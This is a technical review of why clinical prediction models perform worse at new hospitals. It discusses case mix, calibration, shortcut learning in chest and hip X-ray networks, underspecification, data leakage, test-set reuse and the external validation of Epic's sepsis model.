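Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) were the first to apply the model-based AUC on a large scale, in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. They started with 674 published models for patients with acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), patients with heart failure, or healthy people at risk of cardiovascular disease. They looked for clinical trials with the patient-level data needed to run the models unchanged. They could match only 104 models to a trial, mostly because the trials had not collected all the predictors the other models needed. Some models matched more than one trial, which gave 158 validations.

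Clinical experts, who did not know the models' original AUCs, compared each trial with the model's development population. They called a pair related if they found no clinically relevant differences in eligibility, setting or patient characteristics, and distantly related otherwise. The table gives medians. The last row covers only the models for acute coronary syndrome.

| Validations | AUC at development | Model-based AUC | AUC at validation | Loss of margin above 0.5 | Calibration slope |
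|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 49% | 0.64 |
| 57 related | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 30% | 0.77 |
| 101 distantly related | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 55% | 0.59 |
| 28 acute coronary syndrome | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 24% | 0.84 |

In the tests by Gulati and colleagues, the typical model lost about half of its margin over chance, compared with 11% in the published validations that Wessler and colleagues reviewed. One likely reason is that trials recruit patients by strict criteria, so their patients are more alike than those in ordinary care. Many of the trials were also old. Another possible reason is that published validations may favour good results, whereas Gulati and colleagues tested every model they could match.

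### One third, one half or two thirds?

Published readings of these results disagree about how much of the loss is due to case mix. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about one third to it, while Gulati and colleagues themselves put the share at about half. The medians in the table suggest two thirds, because the step from 0.76 to 0.68 accounts for 0.08 of the total loss of 0.12.

The figure of one third comes from swapping the two steps. Van Calster and colleagues describe 0.68 as the validation AUC after adjustment for patient characteristics, and attribute the rise from 0.64 to 0.68 to case mix. By the definition in the original paper, which Van Calster and Steyerberg also worked on, that step measures wrong predictions, and the step from 0.76 to 0.68 measures case mix. The study of bleeding around the brain makes the same mistake when it attributes the gap between the observed and the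 model-based AUC to case mix.

The difference between one half and two thirds is less important. Subtracting the medians is only a rough method, because the median development AUC covers the 76 of 104 models for which it was available, while the median model-based AUC covers all 158 validations.

The group's report to its funder, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, allows a better check. It gives the median loss relative to the model-based AUC as 11% in related cohorts and 33% in distantly related ones. In related cohorts, a typical model kept 70% of its original margin above 0.5. If that was 89% of the model-based margin, the model-based margin was about 79% of the original (0.70/0.89), so case mix accounted for 21 of the 30 percentage points lost, or roughly two thirds. The same calculation for distantly related cohorts gives 33 of 55 points, or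 60%. Gulati and colleagues report two thirds for related cohorts and approximately half for distantly related ones.

On average, case mix thus explains between one half and two thirds of the lost AUC in these tests, but the share varies widely between conditions. For acute coronary syndrome, case mix explains 0.05 of the 0.06 loss, so the models ranked patients almost as well as correct models would have. For healthy people at risk of cardiovascular disease, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.63, and case mix explains only about half of that loss.

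### Harmful decisions and simple repairs

Gulati and colleagues also asked whether using the models would lead to better decisions than ignoring them. They calculated each model's net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients, with w = t / (1 − t).

Here the threshold t is the risk at which a doctor would be equally willing to treat or not. A doctor with a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

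At the hospital with an outcome rate of 5%, the test in the earlier example gives 40 true and 190 false positives per 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts one ninth, so the benefit is 40 − 190/9, or about 19 per 1,000. Treating nobody scores zero and treating everyone scores about −56, so the test helps. At a threshold of 20%, each false positive counts one quarter, so the benefit is 40 − 190/4, or −7.5. A doctor with that threshold would do better to treat nobody, because patients who test positive have a risk of only 17%.

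Gulati and colleagues called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of the better of two defaults, treating everyone or treating nobody. They could calculate this for 132 of the validations, and they repeated the calculation after each of three increasingly thorough updates to the model. The first corrected only the intercept, to match the outcome rate in the trial. The second also multiplied all the predictor weights by a common factor, and the third re-estimated every weight. The table shows the share of validations in which the model was harmful.

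| Version of the model | Threshold at half the outcome rate | At the outcome rate | At twice the outcome rate | Anywhere in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| New intercept | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| New intercept and common factor | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All weights re-estimated | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

Most models were useful when the treatment threshold was close to the average risk. At such a threshold, a doctor has no strong reason to treat or not to treat the typical patient, so even a weak prediction can improve the choice. When the threshold is far from the average risk, either treating everyone or treating no one is already a good choice for most patients, and a model must be accurate to improve on it.

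Most of the models' calibration error was in the overall level of predicted risk and the spread of the predictions. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about half the outcome rate, or five percentage points where 10% of patients had the outcome. Re-estimating the intercept reduced this gap by a median of 56%, and doing this and multiplying all the weights by a common factor reduced it by 93%. Re-estimating every weight separately brought almost no further gain in calibration. The team seems to have updated and rescored the models on the same patients, so a hospital should expect somewhat smaller improvements.

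The 91% figure should be read cautiously as a measure of what goes wrong in transfer. Even after the team re-estimated all the weights on the trial's own patients, 48% of the models were still harmful at some threshold. Shift is an unlikely explanation for that, because those models had already been adapted to the new population. Their predictors may have been too weak to tell apart patients who were so alike. The criterion may also be too pessimistic, as Gulati and colleagues acknowledge, because a model counts as harmful even if it fails only at thresholds that no doctor would use.

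### Similar patients and sound methods

If distribution shift causes the losses, models should lose more where the patients differ more. The median loss was 30% in related cohorts and 55% in distantly related ones. Both case mix and wrong predictions contributed to this difference, since the loss relative to the model-based AUC was three times as large in the distantly related cohorts. The relationship between predictors and outcome, or the measurements, had probably changed in those cohorts.

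Overfitting appears to be a second cause. In the related cohorts, the median calibration slope was 0.77, although clinicians had found no important differences between the patients. A slope below 1 is typical of overfitting. Among the models for acute heart failure, those developed on smaller cohorts lost the most, according to the funder report, which suggests too few outcome events per predictor as a reason.

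The same report tests the role of weak methods more directly, using the published validations rather than the trial data. The group rated 556 models with a short version of PROBAST, a checklist for the risk of bias in prediction studies. Its six items cover how the developers assessed the outcome, how many outcome events they had per predictor, how they handled continuous predictors and missing data, how they selected predictors, and whether they corrected for optimism. The group rated a model at high risk of bias if it failed any item. Only 20 models were at low risk, 529 were at high risk, and seven had too little information to rate.

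The models at low risk of bias lost a median of 0.9% of their margin above 0.5, compared with 12% for those at high risk. After adjustment for other study features, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 28). The gap was similar in closely and distantly related populations.

This is strong evidence that optimism matters. The checklist items concern how developers built and scored a model, which has little to do with where it was later used. If shift alone caused the losses, well-built models should have lost about as much as the others. Still, 20 models are a small group, and developers with good methods may also have had better data or chosen more stable predictors. Weak methods and shift may also reinforce each other, because a model that has learned accidental patterns at one hospital can lose more performance when the patients change.

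### Formal methods for dividing the loss

Several methods try to divide the loss for a single model. In 2015, Debray and colleagues proposed a framework that starts by measuring how similar the development and validation patients are. One way is to train a second model, called a membership model, to predict which dataset a patient comes from. If its AUC is near 0.5, the two groups are almost indistinguishable and the validation mainly tests reproducibility, whereas a high AUC means that the groups differ and the validation tests transportability. Researchers then measure the original model's performance and interpret it in light of how much the groups differ.

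*Transdiagnostic individualized clinically-based risk calculator for the automatic detection of individuals at-risk* applies this reasoning to a tool that predicts psychosis. Before testing the tool on 2,430,333 US patients, the researchers compared the patients' characteristics, follow-up and care settings with those in the development data. The framework makes a result easier to interpret, but a single measure of similarity can't show how much of a loss each difference caused.

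A decomposition does assign amounts. Let r₀(x) be the model's average error for patients with predictors x at the old hospital, and r₁(x) its average error for such patients at the new one. Write E₀ and E₁ for averages over the patients at the old and the new hospital. The change in average error then splits into two parts, as in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025):

change in error = (E₁[r₀(X)] − E₀[r₀(X)]) + E₁[r₁(X) − r₀(X)].

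The first part comes from seeing different patients, and the second comes from a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome. Suppose that 80% of patients at the old hospital are easy to predict, with an error of 0.05, and 20% are hard, with an error of 0.30. The average error is 0.10. At the new hospital, half the patients are hard, which alone would raise the average to 0.175. If the error for hard patients also rises to 0.35, the average becomes 0.20. The different patients account for 0.075 of the 0.10 increase, and the changed relationship accounts for the other 0.025.

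This calculation requires an estimate of r₀ for every kind of patient at the new hospital, and the old hospital may never have treated some of them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, therefore divides the loss in performance into three parts: an increase in patients whose outcomes are harder to predict but who are of kinds common in training, a changed relationship between predictors and outcome, and poor performance on patients who were rare or absent in training. Separating out the third part is useful because the remedy may be to collect data on those patients, whereas a changed relationship calls for refitting.

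An average can also hide a large loss in a small group. The 2025 method, SHIFT, therefore searches for subgroups in which performance has fallen sharply, and then for the variables that could explain the fall. Domain experts must first set the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth finding.

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to the records of 10,693 patients who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained models on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn. They then repeated the test after giving more weight to patients who resembled those in the development data. If a loss disappears after this reweighting, differences in recorded patient characteristics probably caused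 it. If the loss remains, the model may be overfitted, or the link between predictors and outcome may have changed.

Four of the five hospitals showed a loss in the ordinary test. Reweighting reduced or eliminated the loss at three of them, but most of it remained at one. Doctors at that hospital inserted the valve through the leg artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80–95% at the other four hospitals. Reweighting accounts for recorded differences like this, but it works poorly if few patients at the new hospital resemble those in the development data.

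The choice of metric limits what we can conclude from these results. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death and 0 for survival), so a higher score is worse. They chose it because the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each group of patients, which is not true of the AUC. However, the Brier score also depends on the death rate. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would score about 0.026 at the hospital with the lowest mortality (2.7%) and 0.037 at the one with the highest (3.9%). In the study, errors grew as patients became less like those in the development data. If those patients were also sicker, errors would have grown even if the model had predicted every patient's risk correctly.

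Bertsimas and colleagues found that models tended to be worse calibrated at hospitals whose data differed more from the hospital where the model was developed. They studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. For pairs of hospitals, they measured the difference in the joint distribution of predictors and outcome, and the calibration error when a model from one was used at the other. The correlation between the two was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Pairs drawn from only six hospitals are not independent, so these correlations are less certain than their small p-values suggest. Still, one would expect this pattern if shift were damaging calibration, and overfitting alone would not produce it.

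### What share is shift?

The answer depends first on what counts as shift. If it includes any difference between the two sets of patients, a narrower case mix is a shift in P(X), so shift accounts for at least half of the lost AUC in the trial data. The true share is probably higher, because some of the wrong predictions came from changes between the populations. If overfitting lowers AUC about as much in distantly related cohorts as in related ones, it can explain a loss of at most 11% relative to the model-based AUC, and other changes must explain the rest of the 33%. On that assumption, shift accounts for at least 70% of the loss in related cohorts and about 85% in distantly related ones.

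Those figures probably overstate the role of shift in published validations more broadly, because the trial patients were unusually alike. Its role in those validations is much less certain. Wessler and colleagues found a median loss in AUC of 3.7% in closely related populations and 11.1% overall, which would attribute about two thirds of the typical loss to differences between populations. The comparison by risk of bias suggests a far smaller share, since models at low risk of bias lost only 0.9%. The two estimates overlap and rest on different comparisons, so averaging them would make little sense. It seems fair to attribute up to about two thirds of the typical published loss to shift, and the rest to how developers built and scored their models.

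Distribution shift accounts for a smaller share of the loss if it means only a changed link between predictors and outcome. Wrong predictions of every kind caused at most half of the lost AUC in the trial data, and overfitting caused some of them. The published record is not enough to distinguish a changed link from a difference in measurement.

The evidence for shift is stronger for calibration. Fitting a logistic regression model makes its average prediction equal the outcome rate in the development data, so overfitting mainly makes predictions too extreme and has little effect on their average. A wrong average at a new hospital is therefore mostly due to shift or chance. In the trial data, correcting the average removed 56% of the typical calibration error. Rescaling the weights reduced the error further, but that part of the error could come from either overfitting or weaker predictors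 in the new population.

How a hospital can fix a loss depends on the cause. If the outcome rate has changed, a new intercept may be enough. If the model's weights are wrong, the hospital can refit it on its own patients. If the hospital's patients are more alike than those the model was developed on, neither step will restore the original AUC, and only new predictors that distinguish between these patients will help.

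## Why did good held-out scores not warn of the losses?

A held-out test set reflects the same scanners, test-ordering habits and coding rules as the training data, so a model can depend on any of these and still score well. This is the main reason good held-out scores did not reveal the losses. Some held-out scores also overstated performance even at the original hospital, because information about the test patients had leaked into training or because developers had chosen the model by its score on those patients.

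### Shortcuts and random splits

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 held-out chest scans, half of them from patients with a disease. The first model relies on a sign of the disease in the lungs, which appears in 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. The second relies only on a mark that the portable scanner prints on its images. Staff use that scanner mostly for very sick patients, so the mark appears on 90% of the scans with the disease and 10% of those without. Each model classifies 900 scans correctly. At a second hospital, staff use the portable scanner for half of the patients in each group. The first model still classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly there, but the second gets only 500 right, no better than chance.

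A random split can't distinguish these models, because staff chose the scanner in the same way for patients in the training and test data.

A real network can use both clues, and the shortcut then raises its held-out score. Suppose the sign and the mark are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. A model that gives them equal weight has an AUC of 0.97 at the first hospital, against 0.90 for the sign alone. At the second hospital, the combined model falls to 0.80 while the sign alone stays at 0.90. A developer who chose the model with the higher held-out AUC would have chosen the one that does worse at the second hospital.

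*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a real case of this kind. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink recorded the doctors' judgement, so it was a very good predictor in the stored images, but it would be missing in a clinic where the network was supposed to help make that judgement.

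### Hip fractures and scanner models

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) give the clearest measurement of how much a model depends on such clues. They trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York and tested it on 5,970 X-rays of other patients from the same system. The network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

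From the X-ray alone, a network could identify the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predict fairly well whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Variables describing how the hospital handled the patient, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image.

Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets to find out whether the fracture model was using these clues. They kept the 207 X-rays with a fracture and chose a similar number without one, matching the two groups on more and more variables.

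| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables (also body mass index, pain and recent falls) | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than chance (95% confidence interval for the AUC, 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently learned which patients and scanners are associated with fractures, but little about what a fracture looks like. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this. Matching makes patients more alike, which lowers the AUC of any model that relies on their risk factors, but if the network had recognised the fracture itself, its AUC should have fallen little.

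A second model in the same study shows that the problem is avoidable. Gale and colleagues had built a fracture detector using data from emergency patients in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. Badgeley and colleagues give several possible reasons. Gale's team first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas the New York network received the whole X-ray shrunk to 299 by 299, which may erase a fine fracture line. The link between fracture and hospital process was also weaker in the Australian data, and the test was less demanding because those records contained fewer variables to match on.

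### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The hip study tested dependence on local clues but did not test the model at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia detection across hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: Mount Sinai, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

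Much of the 0.931 AUC came from recognising the source of each image. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases but only a fifth of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using the X-ray itself, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network could easily learn to do this, since a similar network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from either institution. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia network on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

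To isolate the cause, they then drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how unevenly the cases were split between the two.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Held-out AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
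| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the source gave no information about the diagnosis, the held-out score was the lowest of the five and almost exactly matched the Indiana result. The more informative the source was, the higher the held-out score was and the further it was from the Indiana result. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, but the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant for all four uneven samples and absent for the even one.

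Training at a single hospital does not remove the risk. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the scanner type to help predict pneumonia there too. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

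In 2020, developers of COVID-19 detectors created an even stronger shortcut by taking all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The network's AUC was 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, a loss of about half its margin over chance. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images instead, where positives and negatives came from the same region, the network did no better on outside images. Its AUC was 0.995 on held-out images and 0.70 on the original set.

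They also tested specific clues by editing images. X-rays often carry a small marker showing the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. In one example, replacing the marker on a COVID-negative image with one from a positive image raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The loss at the new hospitals was the same with simpler networks, and also when patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. That makes it less likely that the loss came from an overly complex model or from a difference in how the outcome was defined.

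DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation can miss shortcuts too. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both the original and new hospitals, a model can use sex as a shortcut at both and still score well. They conclude that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of disease. The evidence for that share is indirect, since it shows that such clues were available in both sets of hospitals but not how much the model used them.

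Other teams found similar gaps. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports high accuracy on COVID-19 images from sources the network had trained on and poor accuracy on images from other sources, and attributes the gap to differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning. A gap can also appear within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on held-out patients and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, although the two collection periods overlapped by more than ten months.

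Newer models still pick up the same kind of information as the older networks in these studies. In January 2025, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* examined ten large models that had learned general features from microscope images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and only one encoded biological features more strongly than the centre, by a small margin. When classifiers built on these features mistook one cancer for another, they tended to confuse images from the same centre. Training on far more images had therefore not removed the clue that misled the earlier networks, although a particular diagnostic model may not rely on it.

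### Underspecification

When the data contain a strong shortcut, the wrong model gets the higher held-out score. In other cases, a good model and a bad one score about the same. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's condition as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is blood pressure from an arm cuff and x₂ is blood pressure from a sensor in an artery. If the two readings always agree at the first hospital, only the sum of the weights affects the predictions there. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) give identical predictions for every patient, so no amount of data from that hospital can distinguish them. At a second hospital where the arterial sensor is often disconnected, the first pair works as before, the second fails and the third is somewhere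 in between. Something as arbitrary as the random starting weights may determine which pair the developers get.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only details such as the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then gave the models three kinds of stress test. Some compared performance between subgroups of patients or images, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, such as images from another type of camera, and some altered a single input to see whether the output changed when it should not. In every application, the models behaved differently from one another on these tests.

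This variation distinguishes underspecification from an ordinary shortcut. If the training data strongly favor a shortcut, every run should learn it and lose about the same amount of performance on external data, but here some runs lost more than others. An external validation of one trained model may therefore not hold for the next version, even if developers retrain it with the same code and data. DeGrave similarly told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that researchers often publish directions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that the same directions can produce a range of models.

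Underspecification is in one respect easier to deal with than a strong shortcut, because a model that works elsewhere may already be among the equally good candidates, and developers could then choose it without lowering held-out performance. But they need information beyond the held-out score to find it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes training several models that must rely on different features and counting how many still perform well. A high count indicates that the data don't determine which model to choose, and that someone has to add knowledge about the task.

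### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it would not have in real use, often information about the test patients. The held-out score is then too high even for the hospital where the developers trained the model. With a shortcut, by contrast, the held-out score is correct for that hospital.

Leakage can occur simply because one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, so the model can recognise the patient. It also happens when developers with few cases add copies or near-copies before splitting the data, which puts versions of the same case in both sets. Sometimes a predictor is a consequence of the diagnosis, as antibiotic orders can be in a sepsis model. External validation may not reveal this kind of leak, because doctors at other hospitals respond to the disease in the same way.

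Choosing the predictors before splitting the data is a less obvious mistake. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 patients with 5,000 predictors unrelated to the outcome. They selected the 100 predictors that correlated best with the outcome across all 50 patients, and only then ran cross-validation. The estimated error rate was 3%, although no model could achieve an error rate below 50% on new patients. The estimate was too low because the selection had already used the outcomes of the patients who later served as test cases.

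*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) compiles 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together found errors in 329 papers. It sorts leakage into eight types, from textbook mistakes to open research problems. Several of the reviews cover medicine. One found errors in 21 of 24 papers, and another, in radiology, found them in all 62. These counts include weaknesses other than leakage, and researchers tend to review research they already distrust, so the rates are weak evidence about medical prediction as a whole.

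Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars. Every paper that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression contained leakage, and the advantage disappeared after correction. None of the errors could be found by reading the papers, so a clinician who looks only at a published AUC can't rule out leakage.

Leakage does not explain the main results on X-rays. Badgeley and colleagues kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, and so did Zech and colleagues for the two institutions they trained on. Their held-out scores were valid estimates of performance on new patients from the same source, but they did not reveal the losses.

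### Reusing one test set

Developers often try many models on one test set and report the best. Part of the winner's score is luck, and a formula limits how large that part can be. Suppose k models are equally good and each score has a standard error s. The chance that a given model's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than z standard errors is at most about e^(−z²/2). Among k models, the expected number that do so is then at most k · e^(−z²/2), which falls to 1 when z = √(2 ln k). The expected gain from picking the best is therefore at most about

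s · √(2 ln k).

With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 80%, s = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. For 100 models, √(2 ln k) is 3.03, so the winner gains at most 3.8 points. Trying 10,000 models raises the limit only to 5.4 points, because the limit grows slowly with k. The size of the test set matters more. With 100 cases instead of 1,000, the limit for 100 models is about 12 points, which would be enough to account for many published losses.

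The real gain is usually smaller, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. It can be larger if developers use earlier scores to design the next model. In an extreme case, someone could submit hundreds of sets of random guesses, keep those that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined guesses would score well on that test set but no better than chance on any other.

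The best evidence on how much tuning to a test set matters in practice comes from outside medicine. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. In 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, tested classifiers on a new set of photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set. Improvements on the old test set corresponded to even larger improvements on the new one, and the order of the models barely changed. If years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage on the new test set.

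Small differences in how the two teams selected images explain much of the fall. The original process kept photographs that human labellers agreed on, and Recht and colleagues tried to match that level of agreement. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise in measuring this agreement had made the new images slightly harder. Correcting for the noise left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 lost percentage points unexplained. The attempt to copy the dataset had thus introduced an unintended distribution shift, which lowered accuracy more than reuse of the test set had.

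### A bound on the error at a new hospital

Theory offers a way to reason from a held-out score to another hospital, but it rarely produces a useful number. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derived the best-known result in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of a model h at the source hospital and ε_T(h) its error rate at the target hospital. Then

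ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The error at the new hospital is at most the error at the old one, plus ½ d(S, T), which measures how different the patients are, plus λ. Two models that the developers could have chosen may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest such difference across all pairs of models. The term λ is the lowest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single available model can achieve.

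To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest total error. At the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate at the target is at most their disagreement rate at the source plus ½ d(S, T). At the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

The bound can be correct and still not help anyone choose between models. Suppose the two scanner models from the beginning of this section are the only ones available. The model that looks for the disease sign is wrong for 10% of patients at each hospital, so λ = 0.20. The models disagree on 18% of scans at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so ½ d(S, T) = 0.32. The bound is 0.10 + 0.32 + 0.20 = 0.62 for both models, although their true error rates at the second hospital are 0.10 and 0.50.

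The bound is usually looser for a neural network. The networks in Zech and colleagues' study could recognise the source of nearly every image. One available model could therefore flag only images from the first hospital while another flags no images from either hospital, and the two would disagree almost always at the first hospital and almost never at the second. That puts ½ d(S, T) near its maximum of 1, and the bound then allows an error rate of 100%. Estimating λ also requires outcomes from patients at the new hospital, and anyone who has those outcomes can measure the model's error there directly.

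### When held-out scores still rank models correctly

The ImageNet result suggests a more modest use for held-out scores. They may be wrong about how well a model will do elsewhere but right about which of several models will do best. Miller, Taori and colleagues studied this in 2021 in *Accuracy on the Line*, comparing the accuracy of many models before and after a shift. For several kinds of photographs and satellite images, the results lay close to a straight line:

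Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. When b is positive and the points lie close to the line, the model with the higher held-out accuracy is usually also the better one after the shift. The constants a and b differ from one shift to another, so someone still needs labelled data from the new setting to know how large the loss will be.

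Hospital data were one of the exceptions. WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, includes small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which models are trained to check for tumours. Models trained in the standard way on images from three of the hospitals reached an average accuracy of 93.2% on held-out images from those hospitals and 70.3% on images from another hospital. Miller and colleagues found that held-out accuracy was a much weaker guide to accuracy at a new hospital in this dataset.

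Later work found the relation reversed in some cases. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, published in 2023, Teney and colleagues showed that models with higher held-out accuracy can do worse after a shift, including on the tissue images. They argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, published in 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a shift that makes a shortcut fail should also break the straight line, so a benchmark that shows a clean line is a poor test of whether models use shortcuts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, also from 2025, by Salaudeen and others, found that an overall line can hide large groups of images, sometimes more than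 half of the new data, for which higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy after the shift.

The pneumonia study contains both patterns. Zech and colleagues trained three networks on unaltered data: one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The networks ranked in the same order on held-out data, with AUCs of 0.750, 0.802 and 0.931, as in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725, 0.756 and 0.815. For the five networks trained on artificially uneven samples, the held-out order was exactly reversed in Indiana. Neither order is certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases, but a reversal is expected when models differ mainly in how much they use a shortcut.

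A held-out score is most likely to rank models correctly when they differ in how well they detect real signs of disease and any shortcuts help them all equally. It is least reliable when only some of the models can use a clue specific to one hospital, for example when one model receives the whole X-ray and another only the lungs. A lead must also be larger than chance and repeated testing could produce. With 1,000 test cases, a lead of one or two percentage points over a hundred other models is weak evidence that a model is better, even at the hospital that supplied the data.

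## Why do developers' figures differ from independent ones?

A developer's figure and an independent one can differ even when both are correct, because the two teams may define the disease differently, count different scores from the model, or test it on different kinds of patients. The best-documented example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software more than half of US hospitals used in 2021. The model is meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, because prompt treatment can save lives.

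### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Epic developed and validated the first version of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters. The model is a logistic regression that regularly updates each patient's score on a scale from 0 to 100, and Epic's documentation gives its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the alert fired in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.

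In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's figures differed from his team's. Epic had counted patients as cases if the hospital billed for sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which require signs of organ dysfunction. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

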